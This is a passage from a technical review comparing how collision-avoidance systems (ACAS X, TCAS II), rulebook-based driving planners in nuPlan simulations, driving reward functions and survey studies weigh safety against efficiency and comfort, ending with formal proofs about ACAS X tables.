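The risk ratio for TCAS II fell from 8.96% to 3.60% between the first two comparisons. Changes to ACAS X cannot explain that, so the simulations probably used different encounters or assumptions. Percentage reductions from different rows therefore can't be compared directly.

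The versions of ACAS X also differ. Holland and colleagues tested a prototype before its first flight trial, whereas the 2018 studies accompanied the first technical standard. From the earlier version to the later one, the safety benefit in the United States fell from 59% to 20%, while the reduction in advisories grew slightly. The designers may have given up some safety to make the advisories more acceptable, but changes in the encounter model could have had the same effect. For the standardised system, 16% to 24% is a better estimate of the safety benefit than 59%.

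Part of the improvement also comes from better sensors, because ACAS Xa can use satellite positions to choose its advisories and TCAS II cannot. In Europe this accounts for the difference between 16% and 24%. Satellite positions matter even more for unnecessary alerts. In the generated encounters between aircraft that would pass far apart horizontally, ACAS Xa issued 87% fewer advisories than TCAS II when both aircraft had a collision avoidance system and broadcast their positions, but only 28% fewer against unequipped aircraft that did not broadcast.

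The fairest tests of the optimised table against the written rules are therefore those in which both systems rely on radio measurements. ACAS X still did better in two such tests, the 2013 comparison and the European one that found a 16% safety benefit. The 60% reduction in European advisories, however, is due to both the new logic and the new data.

The effect of the pilot model is clearest in the European study. For two equipped aircraft, changing only whether one pilot responds changes the result from no significant difference to a 47% benefit. A single figure for the whole airspace therefore depends on how many aircraft have a system and how many pilots follow it.

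### Changing the table and changing the rules

The developers of ACAS X expected it to be much easier to modify than TCAS. According to Holland and colleagues, version 7.1 of TCAS took nearly six years to develop and validate, although it made only a few changes. The TCAS rules are closely tied to one another, to the sensors and to the way aircraft currently fly. With ACAS X, engineers can change a cost, recompute the table and load it onto the aircraft without rewriting the code that reads it.

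Nine versions in fifteen months is strong evidence that this makes experiments faster, but showing that a new table is acceptable still takes a long time. The six years for version 7.1 are not directly comparable, because they included the validation of a finished product. The first standard for ACAS Xa appeared in October 2018, nine years after formal research began, but that was an entirely new system. The revision that EUROCONTROL tested is a better guide to how long a change takes. The FAA's validation report on that revision dates from January 2020, and the European one from June 2022. Some of that time went into building new encounter models, which later studies can reuse, but the safety simulations alone took about three months on a network of computers.

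The optimisation also did not remove the need for human judgement about particular situations. Experts examined hundreds of encounters one by one to decide which advisories pilots would accept. When the existing costs could not express what they wanted, the team added new ones. Automatic searches could adjust the costs, but people still chose the goals. Much of the knowledge behind those goals came from decades of experience with TCAS.

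A cost is also less targeted than a rule. An engineer can write a rule for one type of encounter, although that rule may interact with others. Raising the general cost of an alert affects every state in the table, including those in which two aircraft slowly drift together, so the team had to test everything again after each change.

The table also adapts only to situations that its model includes. The version that Kochenderfer and colleagues tested in 2012 issued 10,363 advisories to aircraft approaching parallel runways, compared with 7,580 for TCAS. Their model did not represent these approaches, in which aircraft fly close together on purpose. A variant called ACAS Xo addressed this problem with a separate table for closely spaced approaches. The pilot selects this mode for one aircraft, and the ordinary table still covers all the others. ACAS Xo therefore works like a set of weights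 that changes with context, where the pilot identifies the context.

The optimised design has made the system more adaptable, mainly because engineers can try a different balance between safety and disruption in days or weeks. It has moved the difficult judgements from the rules to the costs and the model, where they are fewer and more explicit. The evidence does not show that the total effort of designing, checking and approving a change has fallen nearly as much as the time needed to try one.

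### What the encounter models leave out

All these results depend on the simulated encounters resembling real ones, and an encounter model can miss the type that matters most. EUROCONTROL acknowledges that its previous model did not adequately represent the kind of encounter that led to the 2002 collision over Überlingen, Germany. The new model represents traffic from 2015 and 2016, plus one day in 2018, and does not predict how traffic will change. The European study did not simulate encounters between three or more aircraft, because too few had been recorded to model them reliably, and relied on American tests instead.

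Results from the generated encounters also sometimes differ from those from the recorded ones. In the radar data, ACAS Xa caused more deviations of over 300 feet than TCAS II in encounters with unequipped aircraft, 99 compared with 71. In the generated encounters it caused 31% fewer. ACAS Xa reduced advisories by 60% in the radar data but by only 45% in the generated set, so the size of this benefit is less certain than the narrow statistical margins suggest.

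The sensors have had far less testing than the logic. The safety simulations represented about 30 billion flight hours, whereas the software that tracks other aircraft was tested on tens of thousands of hours of data, often from flight trials. EUROCONTROL mentions two recent faults in the tracking software of TCAS II units. They got through careful validation and took more than a year to find and correct. An optimised table offers no protection if such a fault makes the estimated position badly wrong.

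The simulations also assume that pilots respond in the same way however many alerts they have already received, and so cannot measure how alerts affect pilots' trust in the system. EUROCONTROL notes that pilots may learn to ignore advisories after frequent false alerts, so a system that alerts less often may prevent more collisions than its risk ratio suggests. But pilots may also trust the system less if they see another aircraft pass very close without receiving an advisory.

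## Simulated driving with weights, rankings and fallbacks

ACAS X picks from a short, fixed list of advisories, while a self-driving car must choose a path and a speed about ten times a second, under dozens of rules that can conflict. Researchers compare planners for such cars in closed-loop simulation, where the car's actions change what happens next. Many use nuPlan, a simulator that draws on 1,282 hours of recorded driving from four cities, according to *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026).

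In August 2026, Hajieghrary and colleagues used nuPlan to test a practical consequence of their theorems. For a single planning problem, they can compute which weights make a weighted sum choose the same plan as a strict ranking. In the one episode they sampled at every planning step, such weights usually matched the ranking for less than a tenth of a second as the car drove.

### Three planners for one rulebook

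All three planners follow a rulebook with the usual three tiers of safety, traffic law and comfort. It has 25 rules, of which the planners optimise 13. Each planner looks 3 seconds ahead and makes a new plan every tenth of a second.

The weighted planner solves one optimisation per step for all three tiers together. The cascade solves four, one for each tier in turn and another for the performance cost. At ten plans a second, the cascade needs 40 solves a second and the weighted planner needs 10.

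The guarded planner starts with the weighted solve. A monitor then checks which of the three tiers the plan satisfies and compares the result with the pattern recorded when the weights were calibrated. If the two differ, the planner also runs the cascade, and that step then takes five solves.

| Planner | Solves per step | Median time per step |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted | 1 | 1.14 s |
| Guarded | 1, or 5 with a fallback | 6.10 s |
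| Cascade | 4 | 10.85 s |

None of these times is close to the 0.1 seconds available. The software is an unoptimised prototype, so the ratios matter more than the times themselves. The cascade took 9.5 times as long as the weighted planner, which is more than expected from the number of solves.

### What the ranking gains

A first experiment ran five planner settings through 16 types of scenario, each with five random variations of the traffic, for a total of 400 simulated drives. To compare two planners on a scenario, the researchers used the highest priority level at which the planners' violations differed by more than a tolerance, and the planner with less violation won.

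The cascade beat an older planner with a single tier and flat weights in 12 of 16 scenarios, just enough to be statistically significant (p = 0.038). The weighted planner with the usual weights beat the older planner in 11, one too few for significance.

The older planner let the car's outline overlap another vehicle's in seven scenarios. The cascade eliminated the overlap in six of them but introduced a small one in a scenario that previously had none. In the seventh, where the car follows a slow vehicle, the cascade cut the overlap (area multiplied by duration) from 1.245 to 0.074, compared with 9.52 for the weighted planner. The cascade's gains came with a median increase of 596% in comfort violations, a trade-off that a strict ranking allows.

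### Calibrated weights

Engineers usually give the tiers widely separated weights. In this study, the usual weights were 1,000 for safety, 100 for legal rules and 10 for comfort. To find weights that reproduce the cascade's choices, Hajieghrary and colleagues took moments from recordings they had set aside, solved the cascade for each and computed the region of weights that gives the same plan. They then chose the centre of the largest sphere inside that region, with each weight limited to between 1 and 100 million. This worked for 11 of 14 scenario types.

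| Scenario types | Safety : legal : comfort |
|---|---|
| Three, including driving at high speed | 1:1:1 |
| Six, mostly turns | about 2:1:1 |
| Following a slow vehicle | 168:1:1 |
| Changing lane | 1,503:1:1 |

The calibrated weights are nearly equal in nine of the eleven types, but this is weaker evidence for equal weights than it looks. In the three types with a ratio of 1:1:1, the sphere spans the entire search range, and the calibrated weights of 50 million each are the middle of that range. In the other eight, the legal and comfort weights are equal because the sphere touches the lower end of the range for both. Still, the result shows that widely separated weights were unnecessary at most of these moments.

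The usual weights failed instead because the comfort weight was too small compared with the performance cost, although the tiers were in the right order. A later check found that in two scenario types, the comfort weight had to be at least 89 for the weighted sum to match the cascade, and the usual weights set it at 10.

### Weights that expire

In the study, a certificate shows that a set of weights matches the cascade at one moment. To see how long certificates last, the researchers sampled episodes of all 14 scenario types every 2.5 seconds. No single set of weights matched the cascade at every sampled moment of an episode, and the median set lasted for one interval. Weights calibrated at one moment were also right at another moment of the same episode in 85 of 219 comparisons, or 39%.

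Weights probably fail to last because the binding rules, which are the rules that limit the best plan, keep changing. When the car ahead brakes or a lane boundary comes close, a different rule becomes binding and the region of suitable weights moves. In 12 of the scenario types, the set of binding rules was different at every sampled moment, and weights carried over at most 40% of the time. In the two types where the set stayed the same, the weights always carried over. Yet no lasting weights were found in any type, which is consistent with this result only if the comparisons leave out moments when no suitable weights existed.

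The researchers then sampled every planning step of one episode in which the car follows a slow vehicle. Of 144 usable steps, 83 had a certificate. The median certificate was no longer valid at the next step, and the longest lasted 0.3 seconds. The binding rules changed from one step to the next in 140 of 143 cases. Nobody has sampled other scenario types this finely, so they may be steadier.

### A monitor that misses half the lapses

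The guarded planner's monitor is meant to detect when the weights have expired. An exact check would need the cascade's own solution, so the monitor relies on three yes-or-no results, one for each tier. It caught 55% of lapses and raised a false alarm in 17% of the cases where the weights were still right. It caught all 16 lapses in one type of lane change but none of the 16 that occurred while the car was following a slow vehicle. It can miss a lapse because a plan can pass and fail the same tiers as before while moving well away from the cascade's choice.

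Even so, the guarded planner beat the cascade in nine of eleven scenarios, tied in one and lost in one (p = 0.0215). Hajieghrary and colleagues call this result exploratory. They made three comparisons of this kind, which lowers the significance threshold to about 0.017, and the result misses it. Verdicts from single runs matched the overall verdict in only 35 of 53 cases.

An approximation can beat the exact method because the cascade is exact only for each three-second plan, and the best plan now can put the car in a worse position later. For example, a car that slows down a lot to remove a tiny lane violation may then have to merge into faster traffic. The researchers suggest a similar explanation but have not tested it.

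The guarded planner ran the cascade in 35% of steps, exceeding the preset ceiling of 20%. It therefore kept only about half of the weighted solve's time savings.

### Weights chosen by scenario type

The study also tests context-dependent weights. The calibrated planner used separate weights for each of the 11 scenario types, while the other planner used 1,000, 100 and 10 throughout. Without the monitor, the calibrated planner did better in five scenarios, worse in four and the same in two, so adapting the weights brought no detectable gain by the study's measure of success.

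Calibrating the weights brought the planner's behaviour closer to the cascade's. Of the calibrated planner's episodes of legal violation, 46% coincided with one of the cascade's, compared with 23% for the planner with fixed weights. But the cascade had 28 episodes of violation at the vehicle-overlap level, while the two weighted planners had 16 each, so matching the cascade more closely does not necessarily mean driving more safely.

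The more basic difficulty is that scenario types are too coarse for choosing weights. "Changing lane" describes several seconds of driving, but the right weights can change within one planning step. Even a classifier that always identified the scenario correctly would often give the planner outdated weights. A finer classifier would have to predict which rules will limit the best plan, which takes much of the computation needed to solve the cascade.

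This matters most to designers who want a strict ranking, because a table of weights for each scenario type can't reliably give them one, even with perfect classification. Designers who only want sensible trade-offs don't need the weights to match a ranking, so the expiry of certificates isn't a problem for that purpose. But they can't then claim that safety always comes first.

### A faster planner with four tiers

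A weighted planner called W-SQP comes much closer to running in real time. In *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks*, Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (July 2026) tested it on 150 scenarios recorded by the self-driving company Waymo. The planner turns nine families of rules into four tiers of penalties.

| Tier | Rules | Weight |
|---|---|---|
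| Safety | Collisions, road edge | 100,000,000 |
| Regulatory | Speed limit, traffic lights, route | 100,000 |
| Comfort | Braking, jerk, sideways acceleration | 100 |
| Efficiency | Following distance | 1 |

W-SQP squares the violations, which makes the tiers less separate than the ratio of their weights. The safety weight is 1,000 times the regulatory weight, but a regulatory violation only about 32 times as large as a safety violation receives the same penalty. For example, a safety violation of 0.01 and a regulatory violation of 0.32 each add a penalty of 10,000. The units also differ, with the collision term in square metres and the road-edge term in metres. Only the limits on acceleration, steering and speed are hard constraints. The researchers chose squared penalties over linear ones because the solver handled them more reliably.

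On a workstation, the median solve took 28 milliseconds. The slowest of 28,131 solves took 5.74 seconds, during which a car at 20 metres per second would travel 115 metres. The researchers therefore repeated the test with a limit of 90 milliseconds, after which the solver returns the best plan it has found. This cut the slowest solve to 104 milliseconds, and 11.9% of solves reached the limit.

An unfinished plan may describe a movement that the car cannot make. In a separate test on 50 scenarios, the first step of these plans was off by less than a millimetre at the median but by 15.5 metres at worst. W-SQP therefore takes only the steering and acceleration from the plan and calculates the car's next position from the vehicle model. The resulting movement is physically consistent but may still be unsafe.

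### Average parity and specific failures

Compliance is the share of time steps without a violation, counting steps at which a rule does not apply as compliant. On 16 safety and legal rules, W-SQP scored 93.6% and a replay of the recorded human drive scored 93.7%. The average difference was 0.04 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.07 points worse to 0.52 better. Two simpler planners scored 91.8% and 91.5%.

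The average conceals several rules on which W-SQP did significantly worse, and one on which it did significantly better.

| Rule | Priority | Human | W-SQP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping out of bike lanes | 10 | 99.04% | 98.08% |
| Staying off non-traversable surfaces | 9 | 99.98% | 97.12% |
| Staying on the drivable surface | 7 | 100.00% | 97.94% |
| Speed limit | 3 | 99.50% | 97.25% |
| Following distance | 3 | 85.93% | 88.53% |

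It also broke the comfort rules on jerk and hard braking more often, by 3.7 and 2.8 points. The regressions on the two surface rules and the speed limit averaged 4.8 points in the half of the scenarios where W-SQP strayed furthest from the human's path, and were zero in the other half.

An average over rules is a weighted sum, so better following distance can make up for leaving the road. The rulebook ranks the two surface rules well above following distance, which rules out that trade-off. Under the rulebook's ranking, W-SQP drove worse than the human, even though their averages are almost equal.

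Hajieghrary and colleagues also tried equal weights. With all four at 10,000, the average gap on the 16 rules grew from 0.04 to 0.91 points, and with all four at 100 million it was 1.03. So separating the tiers helped W-SQP, although the August study found nearly equal weights that matched the cascade. The difference may come from the form of the penalty. The August study used linear penalties, which can satisfy a rule exactly, whereas W-SQP's squared penalties allow small violations of binding rules, and the weights determine which rule is violated most. The July study also measured compliance with the rules, while the August study measured agreement with the cascade.

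Researchers at Torc Robotics, a subsidiary of the lorry maker Daimler Truck, wrote both papers, with one outside co-author on the first. The July evaluation software belongs to the same rulebook project as the planner. In August, the team added a separately written checker, which agreed on all 55 vehicle overlaps it examined, but they had validated it only for the overlap rule. Both papers describe research prototypes and contain no claims about the company's vehicles.

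### When the score rewards imitation

Two of the other rules in the July evaluation measure how closely the car follows the human driver's recorded path. The stricter one counts a violation whenever the car is more than 2.4 metres from where the human was at that moment. Replaying the recording scores 100% on both rules, no matter how well the human drove.

Suppose the human kept to the left lane of an empty road, and a planner drives in the right lane at the same speed. The planner drives just as safely, legally and smoothly, but it breaks the 2.4-metre rule at every step.

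W-SQP scored 10.1 points below the human on these two rules, which account for 78% of its 1.04-point deficit over all 25 rules. W-SQP lost 44 scenarios to the human and won 32 when every rule was counted, but it lost 30 and won 34 on the 16 safety and legal rules alone. The two likeness rules also skew comparisons between planners. W-SQP scored 89.9% for likeness and the simplest planner 33.0%, although they were only about two points apart on safety and legal rules.

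The researchers address this by reporting likeness separately, which seems right, but the comparison with the human is still not entirely fair. W-SQP uses the recorded path as a weak guide and incurs a regulatory penalty for straying more than 2 metres from it. This may help it stay on the road, but a real car has no recording of the drive it is about to make. The human drive is also a replay, so it cannot react when simulated traffic behaves differently from the original traffic. This may account for part of W-SQP's better following distance.

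### From the 2023 challenge to 2026

nuPlan avoids this problem in its closed-loop score by keeping likeness to the human in a separate, open-loop score. In 2023, the two scores pointed in opposite directions. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, found that a small learned network scored 86 out of 100 for likeness while ignoring all other traffic. When it had to drive, it scored 50 to 54.

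Their own planner, PDM-Closed, scored 42 for likeness but 92 to 93 for driving. The best learned planner they tested scored 72 to 73 for driving. PDM-Closed combines five target speeds with three positions in the lane to make 15 proposals. It simulates each for 4 seconds, assuming other road users keep the same speed and direction, and picks the one with the best score for rules, progress and comfort. If even that proposal is predicted to end in a collision within 2 seconds, the car brakes.

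A hybrid version won that year's nuPlan challenge against 24 other teams. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) describes the planner with the best closed-loop score as "mostly rule-based". The label is accurate in that people wrote the parts that controlled the driving, but PDM-Closed still chooses by a weighted score and relies on an emergency override. Its scoring method also closely resembles nuPlan's, which must have helped its results.

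Learned planners have since caught up. On Val14, a standard set of 1,118 scenarios, the learned planner GIGAFLOW scored 93.8 with reactive traffic, compared with 92.1 for PDM-Closed. In October 2026, after three years of work, *ExecDiffuser* (2026) reported a small lead for a diffusion-based planner, which averaged 85.62 over six nuPlan settings, compared with 84.49 for PDM-Closed.

Learned planners have a larger lead on Test14-hard, a set of difficult scenarios. PDM-Closed scores 75.19 there with reactive traffic, while *MISTY* (2026) reports 82.21 for a learned planner with a refinement step. But the researchers who built the set chose scenarios that PDM-Closed handled badly, so it is bound to score poorly. *RAD-LAD* (2026) describes a rule-based planner that scores 80.53 on the same set, mainly because it can change lanes and find a new route. PDM-Closed can do neither, and this accounts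 for much of the apparent advantage of learning on this set.

*Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026) has the highest Val14 scores among these results, 95.56 with replayed traffic and 94.18 with reactive traffic. It runs PDM-Closed and a learned planner side by side. A shared check rejects any plan predicted to cause a collision within 2 seconds, and a weighted score determines which remaining plan the car follows. If neither plan passes the check, the car brakes hard.

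In their experiments, safety depended far more on the override than on the exact weights. The combined planners caused 40 collisions in the 1,118 scenarios without the check and the emergency stop, and 16 with them. With the same safeguards, one planner alone caused 15 collisions and the other 17, so choosing between them improved the driving score but prevented no more collisions than using the better planner alone. Halving or doubling the weights on progress and on time to collision changed the score by at most 0.33 points.

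Le Large and colleagues attribute ten of the 16 remaining collisions to the benchmark, nuPlan. In five scenarios the car starts in a collision or just before an unavoidable one, and in the other five nuPlan replays objects that were never there or that sensors tracked unreliably.

### How simulated traffic changes the ranking

A planner's score also depends on how the other cars drive. In replayed traffic, they follow their recorded paths whatever the planner does and may drive into it. For reactive traffic, nuPlan normally uses the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula from 2000 that keeps each car in the middle of its lane at a safe distance from the car in front. Dauner and colleagues call replayed traffic excessively aggressive and reactive traffic unrealistically passive.

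In *nuPlan-R*, Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025) replaced the formula controlling the traffic with a model trained on recorded driving. The following table shows the scores of PDM-Closed and Diffusion-Planner, a learned planner, in both kinds of traffic.

| Scenarios and traffic | PDM-Closed | Diffusion-Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Random, formula | 91.64 | 83.21 |
| Random, learned | 90.62 | 88.46 |
| Hard, formula | 75.19 | 68.83 |
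| Hard, learned | 67.33 | 75.70 |

With learned traffic, the ranking of the two planners reverses on the hard scenarios, and PDM-Closed's lead on the random ones shrinks from eight points to about two. The learned cars match recorded traffic better on several measures, including how often vehicles come close to colliding, so the second and fourth rows are probably more realistic. However, the learned planner and the learned traffic are both diffusion models, and the planner may benefit from traffic that is easy for it to predict.

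Both Torc studies used traffic based on the older formula. Changing only the traffic model could therefore alter a gap of a few points between two planners, or a result of nine wins in eleven scenarios. The simulators also give every planner the exact position and speed of the vehicles around it, so none of these experiments tests what happens when a car fails to detect another vehicle.

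## Surveys and choice experiments on setting the weights

Engineers set the weights in the planners and collision avoidance tables described so far by tuning them in simulation or calculating them to match an existing written ranking. Neither method settles how many minutes of delay a small reduction in risk is worth. That depends on what people value, so researchers have put such questions to students and to experts in automated driving. Respondents consistently gave the highest priority to avoiding physical harm. Their answers also give some support to weights that change with the situation, but are much less useful for fixing exact numbers.

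### From stated trade-offs to weights

One way to set weights is to ask people for trade-offs in real units and convert the answers. Suppose a car's utility function covers collision risk, journey time and hard braking. Suppose also that a panel agrees it would accept 2 extra minutes to cut the risk of a collision on a trip by one in a million, and 1 extra minute to avoid one instance of hard braking.

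| Aim | Score of 0 | Score of 1 | Value of the full range | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision risk | 10 in a million | None | 20 minutes | 0.571 |
| Journey time | 30 minutes | 20 minutes | 10 minutes | 0.286 |
| Hard braking | 5 times | Never | 5 minutes | 0.143 |

A weight measures the value of moving an aim from the bottom of its range to the top. The panel values removing a risk of 10 in a million at 20 minutes of delay, so the safety weight is 20 divided by the total of 35. The answers imply that one collision is as bad as 2 million minutes of delay, or nearly four years. If the panel finds that figure too low, it can revise its answers before anyone builds the controller.

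Suppose the car can take either a 24-minute route with a risk of 4 in a million or an equally comfortable 21-minute route with a risk of 6 in a million. The slower route takes 3 minutes longer, but the reduction in risk is worth 4 minutes, so it scores higher, at 0.514 to 0.486 before adding the comfort score.

Later, an engineer adds riskier roads to the system and stretches the safety score so that 0 means a risk of 50 in a million, but leaves the weights unchanged. A risk of one in a million is now a fiftieth of the range instead of a tenth, so it counts for only 0.4 minutes, and the car takes the faster route. The car will now take five times as much extra risk for each minute saved. To preserve the panel's preferences, the weights would have to change to 0.870, 0.087 and 0.043.

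A safety weight of 0.87 can therefore represent the same priorities as one of 0.57. The 0.85 in the robot arm's profile likewise means little until someone defines safety scores of 0 and 1.

Units can cause the same problem. *Stop at red?* (Lopez-Miguel, 2023) calculates how large the penalty for an accident must be for a car to stop at a red light. The value of arriving is 1 divided by the journey time in minutes. In an illustrative case with a 50-minute trip, a one-minute wait and an accident probability of 5 in a million, the penalty must exceed 78.4. If a programmer kept that penalty but measured time in seconds, the car would run the light only when the probability was below about 8 in 100 million, a standard 60 times as strict. Setting the penalty for seconds and then measuring time in minutes would make the standard 60 times as lax.

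### Driving rewards that favour a crash

Many learned controllers get their aims from a reward function, a utility function that scores each step of a drive. In reinforcement learning, the software learns by trial and error to maximize its total score. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 publications that used this method for driving and studied ten closely. For nine of the ten, they could compare the total scores of a car that stays parked and one that sets off and crashes halfway. Seven of the nine reward functions gave the crash the higher total.

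They then tested how much risk each reward function tolerates. If G is the total reward for a trip, the break-even point is the probability of success p at which

G(parked) = p·G(success) + (1 − p)·G(crash).

In an invented example, a successful 10-kilometre trip scores 10, staying parked scores 0 and a crash halfway scores −90. The break-even probability of success, p, is only 0.9, although the penalty looks severe. Driving therefore scores as well as staying parked even if one trip in ten ends in a crash, or one crash for every 95 kilometres driven.

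Under all nine reward functions, driving scored higher than staying parked, even for a car that crashed as often as the researchers roughly estimated a drunk 16- or 17-year-old would. Under the most cautious of the nine, this held even at 2,000 times that crash rate. All nine came from research projects, and one was for a racing game, where real-world standards do not apply.

A small collision penalty is useful early in training, because a driving system that is penalized heavily for every crash may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. But the eight research teams that described their design process all adjusted the rewards by trial and error until the car drove acceptably. Such tuning can hide a bad trade-off until the car encounters a situation that the tests left out.

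Thirteen of the 19 publications also rewarded habits rather than outcomes. One penalised every lane change, which would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian behaving unpredictably.

### Work since 2021

*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that driving researchers still paid too little attention to designing rewards, particularly to conflicts between aims and differences between driving contexts. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposed a score for how closely a reward function's ranking of pairs of drives matches a person's own preferences. The score runs from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement.

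In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) tested this score on 11 practitioners. Each practitioner set eight weights for a simulated spacecraft landing to match an expert's preferences. The eight features have very different scales, so equal weights do not work. Controllers trained with the final weights landed on the pad 63% of the time when the practitioner had seen the score and 20% of the time when they had not. With six people in one group and five in the other, the size of the benefit is very uncertain. Even with the score, participants changed their weights 44 times on average.

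Language models can produce preferences much faster, but not reliably. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, gave a language model a realistic description of the aims for a group of automated cars on a highway. In the first method, the model wrote the reward function directly. In the second, it chose between imagined outcomes, and the researchers fitted weights to its choices. The two methods' scores for agreement with the intended reward were 0.94 and 0.95 when the only aim was speed, but 0.27 and −0.03 when the aims were speed and safe distances. A much more detailed description raised the second method's score only to 0.20. On this task, the method failed when it had to balance safety against progress, which is the main purpose of the weights.

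### Ratings in critical and ordinary situations

*A methodology for ethical decision-making in automated vehicles* (Gros, Werkhoven and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 100 people under 35, recruited on campus, about what a car should consider. Participants read descriptions of ordinary driving and of critical situations, where serious harm was likely. In one critical situation, an empty car with failed brakes approaches a cashier and a lawyer on a crossing. For each situation, participants rated how relevant ten attributes were on a scale from 1 to 5. The mean ratings of four attributes differed clearly between critical situations and ordinary driving.

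| Attribute | Critical | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | 4.61 | 3.91 |
| Psychological harm | 3.69 | 2.81 |
| Legality of the car's action | 2.42 | 3.07 |
| Damage to the car | 2.01 | 3.80 |

Fair innings (the idea that everyone deserves a chance at a full life) and arrival time also differed, but not significantly after a strict correction for ten comparisons. In ordinary driving, participants rated damage to the car almost as relevant as physical harm.

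Gros and colleagues conclude that weights may need to change with the situation, but their ratings are also consistent with fixed weights. When injury is unlikely, physical harm has little effect on a weighted sum even if its weight is very high, and people may rate it as less relevant for the same reason. Relevance ratings also don't give exchange rates, such as how many dented cars are as bad as one broken leg.

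### Choices between two harmful outcomes

A choice experiment does show how much of one consideration people will trade for another. For *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions*, Gros, Kester and colleagues (2025) recruited 89 people at a Dutch university, mostly students. Each read 24 scenarios and chose one of two actions for the car, or neither. The actions differed in physical harm, psychological harm, the victim's responsibility for the danger, the victim's stage of life, legality and environmental harm. The researchers excluded two participants who failed the attention checks and fitted weights to the remaining choices.

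In their model, if one action risks death or serious injury and the other at most a minor injury, the car takes the less harmful one. Otherwise it compares weighted sums, with one set of weights for critical situations and another for ordinary ones. The rule about serious harm comes from a pilot study. The main experiment did not test it, because the researchers expected physical harm to decide every choice between serious and minor harm and so included no such scenarios.

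The weights correctly predicted 63.8% of the choices that were not used to fit them, compared with 50% for guessing. They reflect something real about the group, but they mispredict more than a third of the choices.

Part of the reason is that people disagreed. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 when agreement is at chance level and 1 when everyone agrees, was 0.29. The usual minimum for even tentative conclusions is 0.67. No single set of weights can predict both sides of a disagreement. If the two options were about equally popular overall, an alpha of 0.29 would limit any shared set of weights to roughly 77% accuracy, so the fitted weights got about halfway from guessing to the best possible result. A better model could close some of the remaining gap, but a car with one set of weights would still often act against many people's preferences.

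The separate weights are less reliable than the overall accuracy. In critical situations, replacing a serious injury with a death lowers an action's total by 1.15, while replacing lawful driving with a severe traffic violation lowers it by 1.87. Taken literally, these weights imply that the car should kill someone lawfully rather than seriously injure them by committing a severe violation. Yet every participant said that physical harm should always count, and 21% said that legality should never count. Many of the estimates were strongly correlated, which makes their effects hard to separate. The researchers removed or merged several before testing the predictions.

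A car using this model would also depend on its context classifier. Gros and colleagues point out that braking can turn a critical situation into an ordinary one within the same event.

### Experts on overtaking a cyclist

Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, interviewed 18 experts on automated driving, 12 from academia and six from industry. The experts watched a video of a car behind a cyclist travelling at half the car's speed. Double yellow lines prohibit overtaking, the opposite lane is empty for now, and the passenger has an important meeting.

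The experts consistently put safety ahead of efficiency, comfort and public acceptance. They treated traffic law as conditional. Several thought the car should cross the lines to pass the cyclist, and only one, a specialist in the law on automated vehicles, explicitly said that it should stay behind. One expert would let a car exceed the speed limit when driving more slowly than the traffic would be riskier, but would make it obey the rules at roundabouts even where local drivers ignore them.

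The experts agreed that safety came first, but this did not settle what the car should do because they disagreed about which action was safer. One thought overtaking was risky, while another thought holding up traffic was. Applying a strict ranking with safety at the top would require first deciding which action was safer.

The researchers mainly asked experts what the road users would do next, and inferred the priorities from their explanations. The study is therefore better evidence of which reasons experts consider than of how they would rank those reasons.

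### Imagined dilemmas and written rules

Critics object that imagined dilemmas are a poor basis for routine control. A car will overtake and merge every day but rarely choose between two victims. A questionnaire also presents each outcome as certain, whereas a controller works with probabilities. Only 8% of participants in the choice experiment felt very confident in their answers, and some said seeing the situation would have made them more confident. These are good reasons not to copy the fitted weights into a car.

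They are weaker reasons for preferring written rules, because rankings and thresholds also contain value judgements. The IEC 61508 risk table that Lopez-Miguel uses classifies an accident that kills one person as "tolerable" at a frequency of one to ten in a million and "undesirable" at ten times that, and someone had to choose those boundaries. Censi and colleagues let the priorities in their rulebooks vary with the local driving culture, so someone must also decide which local habits deserve respect.

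Researchers can check rankings against human judgement too. *ScenicRules* (2026) compared a ranked rulebook with people's preferences between possible paths in 92 driving scenarios. The rulebook agreed with the majority about 80% of the time, compared with about 84% for the median participant. Separate rankings for each scenario matched the preferences better. This is some evidence that priorities depend on context, although tuning a ranking to each scenario also makes it easier to fit the data.

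Observing real driving avoids the need to ask people about imagined choices. *Revealed Multi-Objective Utility Aggregation in Human Driving* (2023) uses recorded traffic to estimate how drivers trade safety against progress, and tests whether the trade-off differs between situations. But weights learned this way would reproduce drivers' bad habits, such as following too closely.

### What surveys cannot show about safety

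None of the three studies of human judgement put its weights or priorities into a controller and counted the collisions. A set of weights could match public opinion perfectly and still lead to crashes if the car underestimates the risk of each action. Participants were told who would be hurt and how badly, but a car has to predict this from its sensors.

The experts disagree about the cyclist partly over a question of fact, which is whether it is safer to cross the double yellow lines or stay behind. The answer depends on how far the car can see, how fast oncoming traffic approaches and how following drivers react. Simulations and crash records might settle this question, but interviewing more experts would not.

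## Formal proofs about an optimised controller

Simulations can show how often a set of weights leads to a collision, but only in the encounters they include. For ACAS X, researchers have also proved that the advisories in many entries of the optimised table are safe under simplified assumptions about flight. They also found billions of entries where the table's advisory failed their safety condition although another advisory would have met it.

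### Why the cheapest action can be unsafe

The optimisation guarantees that each advisory in the table has the lowest expected cost, given the chosen costs and a model of how aircraft move, but not that the aircraft stay apart. In the earlier two-step example, waiting had the lowest expected cost but left a 10% chance of a near collision, compared with 4% for climbing at once. Castle, who worked on ACAS X, told the Flight Safety Foundation that the team could design a perfectly safe system that alerted pilots constantly, but that the system also has to suit normal operations.

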